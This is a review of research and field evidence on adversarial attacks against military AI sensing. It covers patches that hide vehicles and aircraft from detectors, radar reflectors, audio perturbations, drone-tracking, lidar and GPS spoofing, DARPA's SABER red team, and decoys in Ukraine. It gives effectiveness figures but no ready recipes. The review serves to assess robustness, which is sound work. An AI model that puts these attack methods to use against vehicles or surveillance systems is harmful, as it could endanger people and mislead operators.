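Du and colleagues, at two Australian universities, had more success from higher up. They filmed a street from a tenth floor, 40 metres up, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres, twice the height at which RAND's patches stopped working. Their detector was YOLOv3, retrained on overhead pictures of cars. They printed two designs on coated paper. One was a 1.19 by 0.84 metre poster for the car's roof, and the other was a set of three strips, each 3.2 by 0.2 metres, laid on the ground around the car.

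They report the detector's average objectness score with the patch as a percentage of its average score without the patch. On the street, the roof poster reduced two cars' scores to between 20 and 34 percent of normal, whether the cars were moving or parked, in sun or shade. The strips reduced one parked car's score to 43 percent of normal and the other's to 75 percent. In the car park, the roof poster reduced the score to 21 percent for a blue car, 51 percent for a grey one and 75 percent for a white one.

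A lower score hides a car only if it falls below the detector's decision threshold, so these percentages are not hiding rates. In the published pictures, one car on the street scored 0.914 without the strips and 0.288 with them, and the scores of two parked cars fell from above 0.9 to 0.315 and 0.396. With the strips on, a detector would miss all three cars at a threshold of 0.5 and report all three at 0.25, though the lower threshold would also produce more false positives.

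The computer tests had suggested that the strips would work better than the roof poster, but outdoors the poster worked better. Woo and Lee offer a plausible reason. A poster stays in the same place on the car, whereas the strips' effect depends on their exact position around it, which changes with the viewing angle and with small errors in laying them out.

The trial favoured the attacker because the researchers knew everything about the detector and calculated each patch from photographs of the same street or car park where they later used it. They did not film a printed random pattern for comparison. In computer tests, random patterns on car roofs had cut scores by 29 percent on the street and 51 percent in the car park, so some of the outdoor effect may come simply from covering the roof.

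The June 2026 study by Woo and Lee takes its outdoor results from Du and colleagues, whom it cites, rather than from a second trial. The eleven scores and the numbers of video frames are identical. The study's new results come from computer tests, again on YOLOv3. On unaltered pictures of the street, the detector's average precision was 56. The roof patch cut it to 6, three strips around the car to 7 and two strips beside it to 11. Random patterns in the same positions cut it to 20, 27 and 40, so covering or surrounding a car lowered precision considerably even when the pattern was not designed to fool the detector.

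### Does a 99 percent successful patch fail every 3.3 seconds?

Zhang and colleagues argue that patches would not protect a moving vehicle even if they worked 99 percent of the time, because the detector would still identify the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds. The 99 percent is an assumption for the sake of argument, not a measurement. At 30 frames per second, and with a 1 percent chance of detection in each frame, the sum is:

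1 ÷ 0.01 = 100 frames, and 100 ÷ 30 = 3.3 seconds

The arithmetic is correct, but according to a note in the RAND study, it assumes that errors are uncorrelated, so a miss in one frame does not make a miss in the next more likely. Under that assumption, the patch would be close to useless. Its chance of hiding the vehicle for ten seconds, or 300 frames, would be 0.99 to the power of 300, which is about 5 percent.

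However, consecutive video frames are nearly identical. A car at 50 kilometres per hour moves less than half a metre between two frames, and the light and viewing angle hardly change, so a patch that works in one frame will probably work in the next. RAND's own trial supports this, because the patches' effect depended heavily on altitude, and a drone stays at roughly the same altitude for many frames. The large differences between cars in Adelaide also suggest causes that persist from one frame to the next.

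In a simple model, each success or failure of the patch lasts for a fixed time, and then a new outcome follows with the same 99 percent chance of success.

| How long each result lasts | Average wait until the detector finds the vehicle | Chance that the vehicle stays hidden for one minute |
|---|---|---|
| One frame (RAND's assumption) | 3.3 seconds | Practically zero |
| 1 second | About 100 seconds | 55% |
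| 3 seconds | About 5 minutes | 82% |
| 1 minute | About 100 minutes | 99% |

In every row, the detector finds the vehicle in one frame out of 100 over a long enough period. Those frames are spread out in the top row, but in the bottom row they come in one unbroken minute after a long gap. In the bottom row, a drone that passes over for only a minute would miss the vehicle on 99 passes out of 100.

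Bunching also helps the searching side, because a full minute of detections gives an excellent track of the vehicle, while a single frame looks much like a false alarm. If the tracking software accepts a vehicle only after detecting it in two consecutive frames, the average wait rises from 3.3 seconds to about five and a half minutes, even with independent errors. RAND's figure therefore holds only if the errors are independent and the software can build a track from isolated detections.

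The searching side can make errors less alike by changing the drone's height or angle. Zhang and colleagues similarly recommend software that resizes each picture, runs detectors suited to different sizes and combines their results. A patch that works at one size is unlikely to work at all of them. This is a sensible response to the weakness their trial exposed, but they did not test it against their own patches.

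### Patches for aircraft

Aircraft suit this kind of attack better than cars because they are larger and spend long periods parked in the open. Adhikari and colleagues, from TNO, the Dutch defence ministry and three universities, tested patches for aircraft against the YOLOv2 detector, using about 850 aerial and satellite pictures. They counted the detections on the unaltered pictures as correct, so the detector's average precision was 100 before any patches were added.

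A patch one-tenth as wide and as high as the box around the aircraft cut average precision to 37.8, while a random pattern of that size left it at 94.0. A patch twice as wide and high cut it to 5.6, but a random pattern of the larger size also cut it to 52.3. Placing the larger patch beside the aircraft worked much less well and left average precision at 83.3. A less colourful patch, which people would find harder to notice, also lost most of the effect. The team never printed the patches. They expected similar results in the real world, but RAND's trial two years later gives reason to doubt that.

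The choice of detector matters at least as much as the size of the patch. Lian, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection*, calculated patches for ten detectors. With a patch on each aircraft, average precision fell to 6 for YOLOv2 but only to between 64 and 84 for five versions of the newer YOLOv5. Patches also varied in how well they worked on detectors they were not made for. The YOLOv2 patch left the largest version of YOLOv5 with an average precision of 78, compared with 97 for a random pattern. The team also photographed patches with model aircraft from several angles and distances, but published only examples, not an overall success rate.

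A different design did much better against the newer detectors. Lian, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *CBA*, left the aircraft bare and put the pattern on the ground around it, since detectors also use an object's surroundings. They printed the patterns on an office laser printer, placed 18 model aircraft on them at a scale of 1:400, and tested 20 detectors. When the pattern was calculated for the detector being tested, ten detectors found none of the aircraft, even at a low threshold of 0.2. A pattern calculated for one version of YOLOv5 also hid all 18 aircraft from seven other detectors.

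These are the strongest results with printed patterns, but they come from scale models, and conditions at an airfield would be very different. At 1:400 scale, a 40-metre airliner is a 10-centimetre model. The full-sized pattern would cover at least 1,600 square metres, and the crew would have to park the aircraft precisely on its outline. The model tests also didn't include haze, wet ground, dirt, or aircraft arriving and leaving. Some of these difficulties would be smaller for a fixed target, such as a wrecked or stored aircraft.

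### Patches that reveal what they hide

A bold pattern on a roof may defeat one detector but give another something easier to find. Van Etten (2022), in *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, first trained a detector to find ten patches from earlier research, including several by TNO. It found them almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 0.999 out of 1. This score combines the share of patches found with the share of detections that were correct.

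Van Etten then generated 24 new patches for buses, cars, trucks and vans in drone photographs, and made many of them partly transparent so that they would be harder to spot. On average, the patches lowered the vehicle detector's F1 score from 0.55 to 0.38. But a patch detector trained on ten of them found the patches with an average score of 0.68, about 24 percent higher than the vehicle detector's score without patches, so the patches were easier to detect than the bare vehicles. Larger and more opaque patches hid vehicles better but were also easier to find.

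Two black-and-white patches were exceptions. The patch detector scored only 0.13 and 0.12 on them, and the better of the two also cut the vehicle score to 0.25. Van Etten suggests the patch detector missed them because they looked so unlike the ten patches it was trained on. A force that relies on patch detection would therefore need to train its detector on many different designs, and an attacker could look for a design missing from that training. All these tests used digital overlays, so they do not show how well printed patches would hide vehicles or how easily they would be detected.

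The table sets the studies side by side. Their measures differ, so the results do not form a ranking.

| Study | Type of test | Detector | Pattern size | Distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Printed, real Jeep | Three Faster R-CNN models | One or more patches on the Jeep or the ground | 0 to 120 m high | No effect above about 30 m |
| Du and colleagues | Printed, real cars | YOLOv3 | 1.19 × 0.84 m poster, or three strips of 3.2 × 0.2 m | 40 and 60 m high | Scores fell to 20–75% of normal |
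| Woo and Lee | Computer | YOLOv3 | Digital versions of the same poster and strips | Pictures from 40 m | Average precision fell from 56 to 6–11 |
| Adhikari and colleagues | Computer | YOLOv2 | 10% or 20% of the box's width and height | Aerial and satellite pictures | Average precision fell from 100 to 38 or 6 with the patch on the aircraft |
| Lian and colleagues, 2022 | Mainly computer | Ten models | In proportion to the aircraft | Aerial pictures | Average precision fell from 100 to 6–84 with the patch on the aircraft |
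| Lian and colleagues, 2023 | Printed, 1:400 models | 20 models | Ground pattern about as large as the aircraft | Model scale | Ten models found none of 18 aircraft |
| Van Etten | Computer | YOLTv4 | 12–30% of the vehicle's area | Drone pictures from mixed heights | F1 score fell from 0.55 to 0.38 on average |

### Simulated reflectors against radar

Paint does not hide a vehicle from synthetic aperture radar. An enemy has to change the radio echoes, and a cheap way to do so is a *corner reflector*, three metal plates that meet at right angles and send a radar pulse straight back. A reflector a foot wide can have a radar cross-section, a measure of echo strength, of 500 square metres. It appears as a bright spot that can cover what lies next to it.

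Zhang and colleagues tested reflectors only in simulation. They took their public set of radar scenes, which contain ten types of military vehicle, and added the calculated echo of a one-foot reflector to the centre of each vehicle. The detector's mean average precision, a measure of detection accuracy averaged over the ten types, fell from 57 to 32 percent. Reflectors at random places in the scene had no effect, which suggests that the drop came from covering the vehicles and not from clutter in general.

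The team then retrained the detector on scenes with reflectors on the vehicles, and its score recovered to 56 percent. This is the best evidence in the study that a force can repair such a weakness quickly. But the force must first notice the attack, and the simulation tested the retrained detector on the same kind of reflector, in the same central position, as in its training. The team expected that larger reflectors, or several together, might cover a vehicle completely and leave the software nothing to learn from, but did not test this.

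Bright spots also attract attention, because simple software can find them without machine learning and a commander may then send a camera to look. Zhang and colleagues consider transmitters that send false echoes to the radar a more serious threat, but these exploit the radar itself and can also mislead human analysts. They conclude that, apart from cyberattacks, AI adds little new weakness to radar. Their simulation supports this for small reflectors, but not for every object an enemy might put in the scene.

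### Voice recordings and simple noise

For its third sensor type, signals intelligence, RAND tested software that identifies speakers in intercepted voice messages. The team used recordings of 100 Mandarin speakers to compare a calculated attack with three crude ones. The calculated attack adds faint static to a recording. In one demonstration, people still heard "we plan on retreating", but a transcription program wrote "continue forward".

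| Change to the recording | Speakers correctly identified |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Calculated static | 70% |
| Ordinary static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

One of the simplest methods, cutting the recording's sampling rate (measurements per second) by 10 percent, was also the most effective. It greatly reduced accuracy without an audible difference. This supports RAND's broader view that an enemy often has cheaper options than a calculated attack. Poor equipment or a bad connection could also cause the same failure by accident.

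However, the comparison put the calculated attack at a disadvantage, because its inventors had designed it to fool transcription and Zhang and colleagues used it against speaker identification. The attack also required full knowledge of the model and failed after radio transmission, although in the team's test even the unaltered recordings arrived too noisy for automatic transcription. The researchers note that a newer attack, FAKEBOB, needs no access to the model's parameters and had succeeded 70 to 100 percent of the time when played through the air. Those tests took place in quiet laboratories with the loudspeaker next to the microphone. Even so, RAND judged attacks on speech software closer to practical use than those on cameras or radar.

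### What sensor fusion can correct

A patch that misleads a camera does not affect a radar or a radio receiver, so Zhang and colleagues recommend combining all three. The benefit depends on how the software combines them. Suppose three sensors each detect 80 percent of targets and make independent errors. If the software reports a target when at least two agree, it finds about 90 percent of targets. If a patch then blinds the camera completely, the other two must both detect the target, and the detection rate drops to 64 percent. Software that accepts a report from any one sensor would still find 96 percent, but it would also pass on every sensor's false alarms.

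Real sensors can also fail together. RAND gives the example of an accident that involved no attacker, in which an Uber test car with cameras, radar and laser sensors killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. In the 5.6 seconds before the crash, the software changed its classification of the pedestrian at least six times. Each time, it discarded the record of the pedestrian's earlier movement, so it could not predict that the pedestrian would cross the car's path.

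Zhang and colleagues conclude that a simple vote is not enough, and that the software should keep a continuous record of each object and match new detections to it, even when the label changes. Uber later made a similar change, and according to US accident investigators the new version would have avoided the collision. RAND did not build or attack a fusion system, so its case for using fusion to counter deliberate deception rests on reasoning and on this accident.

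### How dangerous are these attacks?

Zhang and colleagues concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the Pentagon than academic research implies. They could not reproduce some published attacks at all and suspected that researchers had selected the best examples. By contrast, the philosopher David Danks has argued that adversarial attacks could destabilise military AI.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. RAND asked whether an enemy could meet the demanding goal of reliably concealing one valuable target from several sensors. An attack that falls short of that goal can still make a military system less stable. If operators learn that a detector sometimes reports one vehicle as two or loses it at certain heights, they may stop trusting it even when it is right, or spend time checking everything it reports.

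Researchers disagree about whether patches are practical. Zhang and colleagues think an enemy would usually do better with ordinary concealment. Adhikari and colleagues consider a small patch more practical than a camouflage net for something as large as an aircraft, which is hard to cover and may keep a recognisable outline under the net. A patched aircraft remains obvious to a person, so the patch helps only if nobody examines the images in which the software finds nothing. That is realistic for routine surveillance, which produces far more footage than analysts can watch, but much less so for an airfield that analysts already know.

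The outdoor evidence favours RAND's position on hiding moving vehicles from high altitude. In the Adelaide trial, some cars kept three-quarters of their normal detection score, even though the patterns were designed with full knowledge of the detector and photographs of the exact location. It is less clear whether patterns can hide aircraft on the ground, because those patterns can be much larger but the strongest results come only from models. Both trials with real vehicles used detector designs from 2018 or earlier, so they provide little evidence of how current military software would perform. Red-team tests, such as those in a programme at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, could help to fill that gap.

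RAND also limited its study to hiding targets and left decoys for later work. Creating a false target may be easier than hiding a real one, because a vehicle has to stay hidden through a whole flight, while a decoy needs to appear only long enough for someone to spend time on it. Van Etten proposed testing whether a simple pattern in an empty field could make a detector report a full car park. Zhang and colleagues point out that such attacks also help the defender, because each false alarm provides a new training example. But this helps only if someone recognises the alarm as false. Armies already use inflatable and wooden decoys in war, and people as well as software have to judge whether those targets are real.

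## Tests of autonomous vehicles and drones under deliberate interference

An analyst may have minutes or hours to notice that software has misread an aerial photograph, but a self-steering vehicle acts on its sensor readings many times a second. An attacker who misleads the sensors can therefore change the vehicle's course before anyone intervenes. Whether this happens depends on the rest of the vehicle's software, which can correct a wrong reading or make it worse.

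### From sensing to steering

Self-driving cars, ground robots and drones share a basic loop, according to *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 121 papers on sensor attacks and defences. Cameras, radar and other sensors record the surroundings. The software works out where the vehicle is and what is around it, predicts how other objects will move, plans a path, and sends commands to the motors, brakes or rotors. As the vehicle moves, the sensors record a new scene and the loop repeats.

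The software can correct a brief error because it doesn't fully trust any single reading. It calculates where the vehicle should be from its last position and speed, then moves that estimate only part of the way towards the new measurement:

new estimate = expected position + k × (measured position − expected position)

Suppose k is 0.2 and one false reading puts the vehicle 10 metres too far left. The estimate shifts by 2 metres, and the next two correct readings reduce the error to 1.6 and then 1.3 metres. If the false readings continue instead, the error grows to 3.6 metres after the second and 8.9 metres after the tenth. Many vehicles use a *Kalman filter*, which works this way but adjusts k according to how reliable each sensor seems.

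A car's prediction software can amplify a detection error. Zhang, Luo and colleagues give the example of an attacker who makes a car detect another vehicle that isn't there. Placing this false vehicle within five metres, where the car would brake at once, is technically difficult. The attacker can more easily place it further away and make it appear to move into the car's path. The software then predicts a collision, and the car brakes hard. The attacker has to keep the false vehicle visible and moving plausibly over many successive readings.

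An attack that fools one component may have no effect on the vehicle. The survey covered 59 attacks on object detection or self-location, and researchers had tested only four of them against sensor fusion.

### A drone that flies too close

The loop can also make a small error large when the vehicle's own movement adds to it. Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *FlyTrap*, using a printed umbrella against drones that follow a person. Such a drone draws a box around the person in its camera image and moves to keep the box the same size, so it flies closer if the box shrinks.

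The pattern on the umbrella makes the software draw the box around a small part of the umbrella instead of the whole person. The drone flies forward until the box is back to its original size:

final distance = starting distance × (size of false box ÷ size of correct box)

If the false box is half as high as the correct one, a drone that starts 12 metres away stops 6 metres away. The researchers also designed patterns that make the box keep shrinking as the drone approaches, so the drone never reaches a stopping point.

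The researchers first tested the patterns on tracking models whose workings they fully knew. For safety, someone carried the drone forward by hand until the tracking box returned to its original size. From all seven starting distances, the drone came within half a metre with the progressive patterns but never with the simpler ones.

Xie and colleagues then flew three commercial drones ten times each, without access to their software. The DJI Mini 4 Pro started 12 metres away and never crashed, but it came within 9 metres, close enough for a net gun, on six flights and within 6 metres on three. The lighter DJI Neo and HoverAir X1 follow people at about 2 metres. The Neo crashed on six flights and the X1 on eight. Only one of the umbrella designs worked on these drones, which suggests that the pattern mattered, not just the umbrella.

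Software can check for boxes that move or change shape in ways a person would not. On recorded video, one such check detected 61 percent of the original attacks, but only 3 percent after the researchers redesigned the pattern to pass it. The attack would be most useful against a surveillance drone that has to keep its distance, and of little use against a drone meant to hit its target.

### Altered signs and road markings

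Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, found that stickers on road signs rarely fool production cars, although they often fool the AI models that researchers train themselves. The team borrowed or rented four car models from 2023 and 2024 and reproduced three published methods for hiding stop signs and speed-limit signs. They calculated the sticker patterns on freely available AI models because carmakers keep their software secret. On sunny afternoons, they drove the cars towards the altered signs at 5 miles (8 kilometres) per hour on the roof of a car park.

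Attacks using 28 of the 30 combinations of car, sign, method and stand-in model failed on all three runs. The other two combinations hid a stop sign from the same car every time. The overall success rate was 6.7 percent, compared with an average of 51.6 percent in the original papers. The team recorded whether each car displayed the sign to its driver, not whether it braked.

The failures may be due to the cars' memory of signs. Three of the four cars still had a sign in memory a minute after the team had shown it for one second. To hide a sign from such a car, an attacker has to prevent detection at every moment when the car could detect it, whereas a fake sign has to be detected only once. If the car has ten independent chances to detect a sign, a pattern that works 90 percent of the time at each chance hides the sign on only 0.9¹⁰, or 35 percent, of approaches. A fake sign that works 10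 percent of the time at each chance is detected on 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 percent, of approaches.

However, sign memory cannot explain every failed attack, because the one car without it resisted all six. The car that missed the stop signs also had sign memory.

The best-known test of road markings, now mainly of historical interest, took place in 2019, when Tencent's Keen Security Lab used small stickers on the road to steer a Tesla on Autopilot towards the oncoming lane. Some newer systems build a detailed map of the road as they drive. Zhang, Luo and colleagues cite research in which a single roadside flashlight or printed patch corrupted such a map.

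### False lidar returns

Lidar measures distance by sending out laser pulses and timing their reflections. An attacker can shine a laser into the sensor so that it records false distances, which can make it detect an object that isn't there or miss a real one. Newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses or give them a recognisable pattern, which makes false pulses easier to reject.

In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues aimed a laser from the roadside at a car travelling at 60 kilometres per hour. Their equipment could track the car's lidar from 110 metres away, and the attack hid objects from the lidar at least 96 percent of the time until the car was 20 metres away. A car at that speed needs about 20 metres to brake, so by then it would be too late to stop. The attacker has to keep the laser on the lidar for the preceding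 90 metres, or about five and a half seconds.

In a separate test, the team attacked a vehicle controlled by Autoware, a widely used self-driving program. The vehicle failed to detect an object the size of a large car and hit it. This is stronger evidence than the high-speed test because the detection error carried through to the vehicle's driving, but the conditions were much easier for the attacker. The vehicle was moving at 5 kilometres per hour, at night on a private road, according to Sato and colleagues' project website. No single test combined high speed, self-driving software and a collision.

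An attacker may be able to deceive lidar with ordinary flat mirrors instead of a laser. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes experiments in which such mirrors redirected lidar beams, creating false obstacles or hiding real ones. The errors disrupted Autoware's object detection and led to hazardous driving decisions.

Lidar also helps vehicles locate themselves by matching the shapes around them to a map. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) used false laser returns to cause position errors of more than 4.2 metres, which is wider than a typical traffic lane, in real-world tests on ground vehicles with three common location programs. Such attacks often fail in cities and indoors, where many distinctive shapes help the software find its position. Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) overcame much of this resistance in *D-SLAMSpoof* by changing the false shapes over time. They also developed a defence that compares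 the lidar position with one calculated from inertial sensors, which measure the vehicle's acceleration and rotation. A laser cannot alter those readings, and the comparison detected the attacks and reduced the position error.

### False satellite signals

A GPS receiver calculates its position from satellite signals that are very weak when they reach the ground. Civilian signals carry no proof of their origin, so a receiver may accept a stronger false signal, as *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026) explains. Because a sudden jump in position is easy to notice, attackers often begin with a signal that matches the real one and increase the error slowly, so that the vehicle's filter accepts each small change.

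In a classic outdoor test in 2012, a University of Texas team sent false GPS signals to a small helicopter drone at White Sands, New Mexico. The drone dropped towards the ground until a safety pilot took over.

*GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV* (2025) reports shifting the estimated position of a simulated drone by 0.0003 degrees of latitude, or about 33 metres, every three seconds. The researchers fed the false positions directly into the link between the simulated sensor and the autopilot, so they did not have to overpower a real signal by radio. The experiment therefore shows how the autopilot responds to bad data, but not how easily an enemy could supply it.

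*Trust-Aware Sequential Decision Making and Rollout Planning for Resilient Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) uses recordings of real spoofing, including about 158,000 observations from a drone. Signal strength, timing and similar measurements helped reveal the attacks, but stealthier attacks looked more like normal reception.

Small position errors matter more in a swarm. Most defences for single drones ignore errors of up to 10 metres, because ordinary GPS can be that far off. In a swarm, each drone adjusts its flight to its neighbours, so a shift of a few metres in one drone's position can cause others to collide.

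Zhang, Luo and colleagues consider satellite spoofing hard to control precisely, particularly when the vehicle also uses lidar, cameras and inertial sensors. An attacker needs less precision to stop a vehicle from reaching its destination than to steer it off the road at a particular point.

### Cut and falsified control links

Many military vehicles and drones exchange data with a human operator by radio. Jamming can cut this link, leaving the vehicle to rely on its own software or a programmed response such as stopping. Encryption makes it harder for an attacker to send false commands that the vehicle accepts as genuine.

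An enemy could also jam the link to the operator first, then deceive the sensors when nobody is left to notice. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), by Bastian, a DARPA programme manager, outlines a plan for an exercise in which a red team would use electronic warfare to hijack or remove human control of a drone, then mislead the software that takes over. Public results from such a combined attack on a complete vehicle are hard to find.

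### What changes in military use

Most of these tests involved consumer products or vehicles built for roads. Military ground vehicles often have no lane markings, signs or detailed map to follow, so attacks on those features matter less. Their software must solve harder problems, such as determining whether tall grass hides a ditch. An error can stop the vehicle without any enemy action.

Sato and colleagues assumed a straight, flat road and a lidar at a known height. It would be harder to keep a laser on a vehicle for several seconds as it pitches and rolls across a field. But open desert has fewer distinctive shapes for lidar to match, so false returns may be more effective at misleading the vehicle about its position.

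Jamming is common in war, so designers try to do without satellite navigation. DARPA's Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency (RACER) programme, which began in 2021, developed software that drives different ground vehicles off-road without GPS or mapped routes. Driving without GPS removes one means of attack but makes the vehicle more dependent on its cameras and lidar.

Xie and colleagues point out that an attacker could buy a commercial drone and reverse-engineer its tracking software. An enemy could do the same with a captured military vehicle, which could turn a black-box attack into something close to a white-box one. The vehicle's owner can respond by changing the software. According to DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026), retraining a model for new terrain now takes a day instead of weeks. Fast retraining is risky, however, if the new data comes from ground where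 the enemy can plant misleading objects.

### Trials of uncrewed vehicles

Armed forces have tested many uncrewed vehicles since 2025, but a trial against an opposing force differs from one against someone trying to deceive the vehicle's software. In an October 2025 demonstration at Fort Hood, Texas, US Army engineers used a heavy RACER vehicle with a rocket-launched explosive line that clears a path through a minefield. The following month, soldiers who play the enemy at the National Training Center in California sent smaller RACER vehicles on long-range reconnaissance during a live exercise against the unit in training.

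DARPA quotes a sergeant who said the system was working very well, but it doesn't report how many runs failed or how often humans intervened. It also reports no attempt by the other side to mislead the vehicles' sensors. The exercise is good evidence that soldiers found the vehicles useful, but we can learn little from it about how well the vehicles resist attack.

Later trials were larger or closer to combat tasks. A brigade of the 101st Airborne Division used robots to breach obstacles during a training rotation, which its commander described as successful (Welch, *Preparing for the future fight*, 2026). Soldiers at Fort Bragg tested uncrewed systems for similar work in August 2026 (Oliverio, *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight*, 2026). In July, nearly 10,000 troops from five countries tested drones, autonomous vehicles and electronic-warfare equipment in the Mojave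 Desert (Hürriyet Daily News, *10,000 troops test drones, AI in Mojave exercise*). An exercise that includes both jammers and autonomous vehicles does not by itself show how well the vehicles coped with jamming.

The clearest public account of a failure involves the US Navy's autonomous boats and no adversary. During a test off California in 2025, one boat stalled and another ran into it and vaulted over its deck, Reuters reported that August. Weeks earlier, another autonomous boat had suddenly accelerated while under tow and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. Reuters traced the Navy's problems to software failures and human error. If a vehicle sometimes stalls on its own, its owner will struggle to tell whether an enemy caused the next stall.

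### SABER, a red team for military AI

DARPA set up Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) to test complete military systems against an active attacker. According to Bastian's March 2025 presentation, it did so because adversarial attacks on AI "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings". The security risks of such systems on the battlefield "remain largely unknown", according to DARPA's *SABER* page. This lack of evidence does not show that the systems are either safe or easy to defeat.

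The red team combines four kinds of method, which DARPA abbreviates as PACE: physical changes to the surroundings, adversarial AI, cyberattacks and electronic warfare. For example, it might break into a computer, copy a model's weights and use them to design a better adversarial patch. DARPA's call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), limits the programme to attacks on the AI components. The red team may use a cyberattack to change what the vehicle perceives, but it may not take over the steering directly.

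Unlike the attackers in many laboratory studies, SABER's red team is to receive no passwords or model weights in advance. DARPA will also compare several levels of access, from full knowledge to almost none, according to its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). The red team will also have to deal with several sensors at once and will test poisoned training data.

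SABER consists of two nine-month exercises with four experiments each. In the first, the red team tries to slow an autonomous ground vehicle on its way to a destination. In the second, it tries to make drones fail at reconnaissance or strike missions. The ground vehicle is expected to carry cameras, thermal sensors, GPS, lidar and radar. The drone will probably have only cameras and thermal sensors, so its software will have fewer sources of data to check against each other.

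DARPA scores the red team with this formula:

R = 1 ÷ (a·P + b·T + c·C)

P is the vehicle's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, each converted to a common scale, and the weights a, b and c add up to one. If an attack cuts a vehicle's speed from 20 to 15 kilometres per hour, P is 0.75. With T at 0.5, C at 0.25 and equal weights, R is 2. DARPA's goal for the last experiment is a 40 percent improvement on the first, or 2.8 in this example. The red team could reach that figure just by cutting T to 0.2 and C to 0.12, without slowing the vehicle any further. A higher score would therefore not necessarily mean more damaging attacks.

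The main contracts came almost a year after the call for proposals. BidPulsar's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* lists an award of about $4.7 million to Lockheed Martin on 1 February 2026. BAE Systems received $3.9 million the same month, according to Military Aerospace's *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a $4 million contract to develop physical attack techniques and take part in field tests.

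HigherGov's *HR001126CE030* shows that the BAE contract runs until 31 January 2028. The 24-month schedule begins with four months of preparation. If it started in February 2026, the ground-vehicle exercise would run from June 2026 to February 2027 and the drone exercise from March to November 2027, though DARPA may have changed these dates.

No SABER results appear to have been published by early December 2026. The exercises require Secret-level clearance, and DARPA must approve any publication, so outsiders may learn little even after the programme ends. SABER does not fund stronger defences. The red team will share its findings with the teams that supply the vehicles, and those teams will have to fix the weaknesses outside the programme.

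## Evidence from recent wars: decoys, jamming and strikes on the wrong target

Wars test recognition systems against real enemies and under time pressure, but armies seldom measure or publish the results. Most accounts of successful deception come from the side that carried it out. Outsiders learn about mistaken strikes from official inquiries, leaks and organisations that record civilian casualties.

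### Decoys in Ukraine

In August 2022, the Washington Post reported that Ukraine had put out wooden copies of HIMARS, an American truck-mounted rocket launcher. Russian drone operators spotted the copies and passed their positions to warships in the Black Sea. According to a senior Ukrainian official, the ships fired at least ten Kalibr cruise missiles at the copies within a few weeks.

Ukraine meant these decoys to fool the people watching the drone video, and nothing in the account suggests that recognition software was involved. The missile count shows how much Russia wasted on the decoys, but not how many decoys Ukraine had put out or how many the Russians recognised as fakes. Metinvest, a Ukrainian steel company that builds metal decoys, told CNN in 2023 that it counted the decoys Russia destroyed but not the ones it made, so its count has the same gap.

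A detector trained on photographs of real launchers would probably mistake a good copy for a real one, because it has the same shape and colours. Sensor fusion could expose a wooden launcher, which has no warm engine and returns a different radar echo. To counter this, the Czech company Inflatech sells inflatable vehicles that also imitate the heat and radar echo of real ones.

Since 2024, Russia has mixed cheap unarmed decoy drones such as the Gerbera, built largely of foam, into its attacks with Shahed drones. Many carry a Luneburg lens, a small ball that returns a strong radar echo, so they look like larger drones on a radar screen. This deceives both the radar, which shows a target worth attacking, and the crew, who must decide whether to fire an interceptor at it.

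Ukraine's air force publishes daily counts of the drones it shoots down and of those that disappear without reaching a target. The second count often combines unarmed decoys with attack drones that electronic warfare sent off course, including some whose satellite navigation Ukraine had spoofed. The counts therefore don't show how well decoys or electronic warfare work.

### Painted aircraft and tyres on bombers

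Satellite pictures from 2023 show outlines of bombers that Russia painted on the concrete at Engels, a base for its long-range aircraft. Britain's defence ministry later described similar outlines of ships on quaysides and thought Russia probably meant them to confuse drone operators. A painted aircraft casts no shadow, and outside analysts soon identified the fakes in commercial satellite images. Neither Russia nor Ukraine has published evidence that anyone attacked one by mistake.

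In 2023, Russia also began covering the wings and bodies of real bombers with car tyres. Observers at first disagreed about the reason. A NATO official told CNN that the tyres seemed to be protection against drones. Others suspected that Russia wanted to confuse missiles that compare the view from an onboard camera with a stored picture of the target.

In September 2024, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, told an audience at CSIS that many computer vision models have trouble recognising an aircraft with tyres on its wings. This supports the explanation that the tyres are meant to confuse software, since a person looking at the same picture still sees a bomber.

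The explanation is plausible because tyres break up the outline of the wing and change its colour and heat, and a model trained on bare aircraft was given no examples like this. The tyres work more like an unfamiliar condition than like the adversarial patches in laboratory studies, since no one has to calculate a pattern. Moore's remark is evidence of a weakness that American officials recognised. It does not show how much protection Russia gained, because Moore gave no detection rates with and without tyres and did not name a weapon that had missed because of them.

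The effect may also have been temporary. When RAND retrained its simulated radar detector on vehicles with reflectors, the detector regained nearly all its lost accuracy. Developers could likewise retrain an image-recognition model on satellite pictures of tyre-covered bombers, which are easy to obtain.

Footage of Operation Spiderweb shows Ukrainian drones flying into bombers with tyres on their wings, which suggests that the tyres gave little physical protection against those drones. The footage does not show whether tyres can confuse automated target recognition, because human operators chose the final targets.

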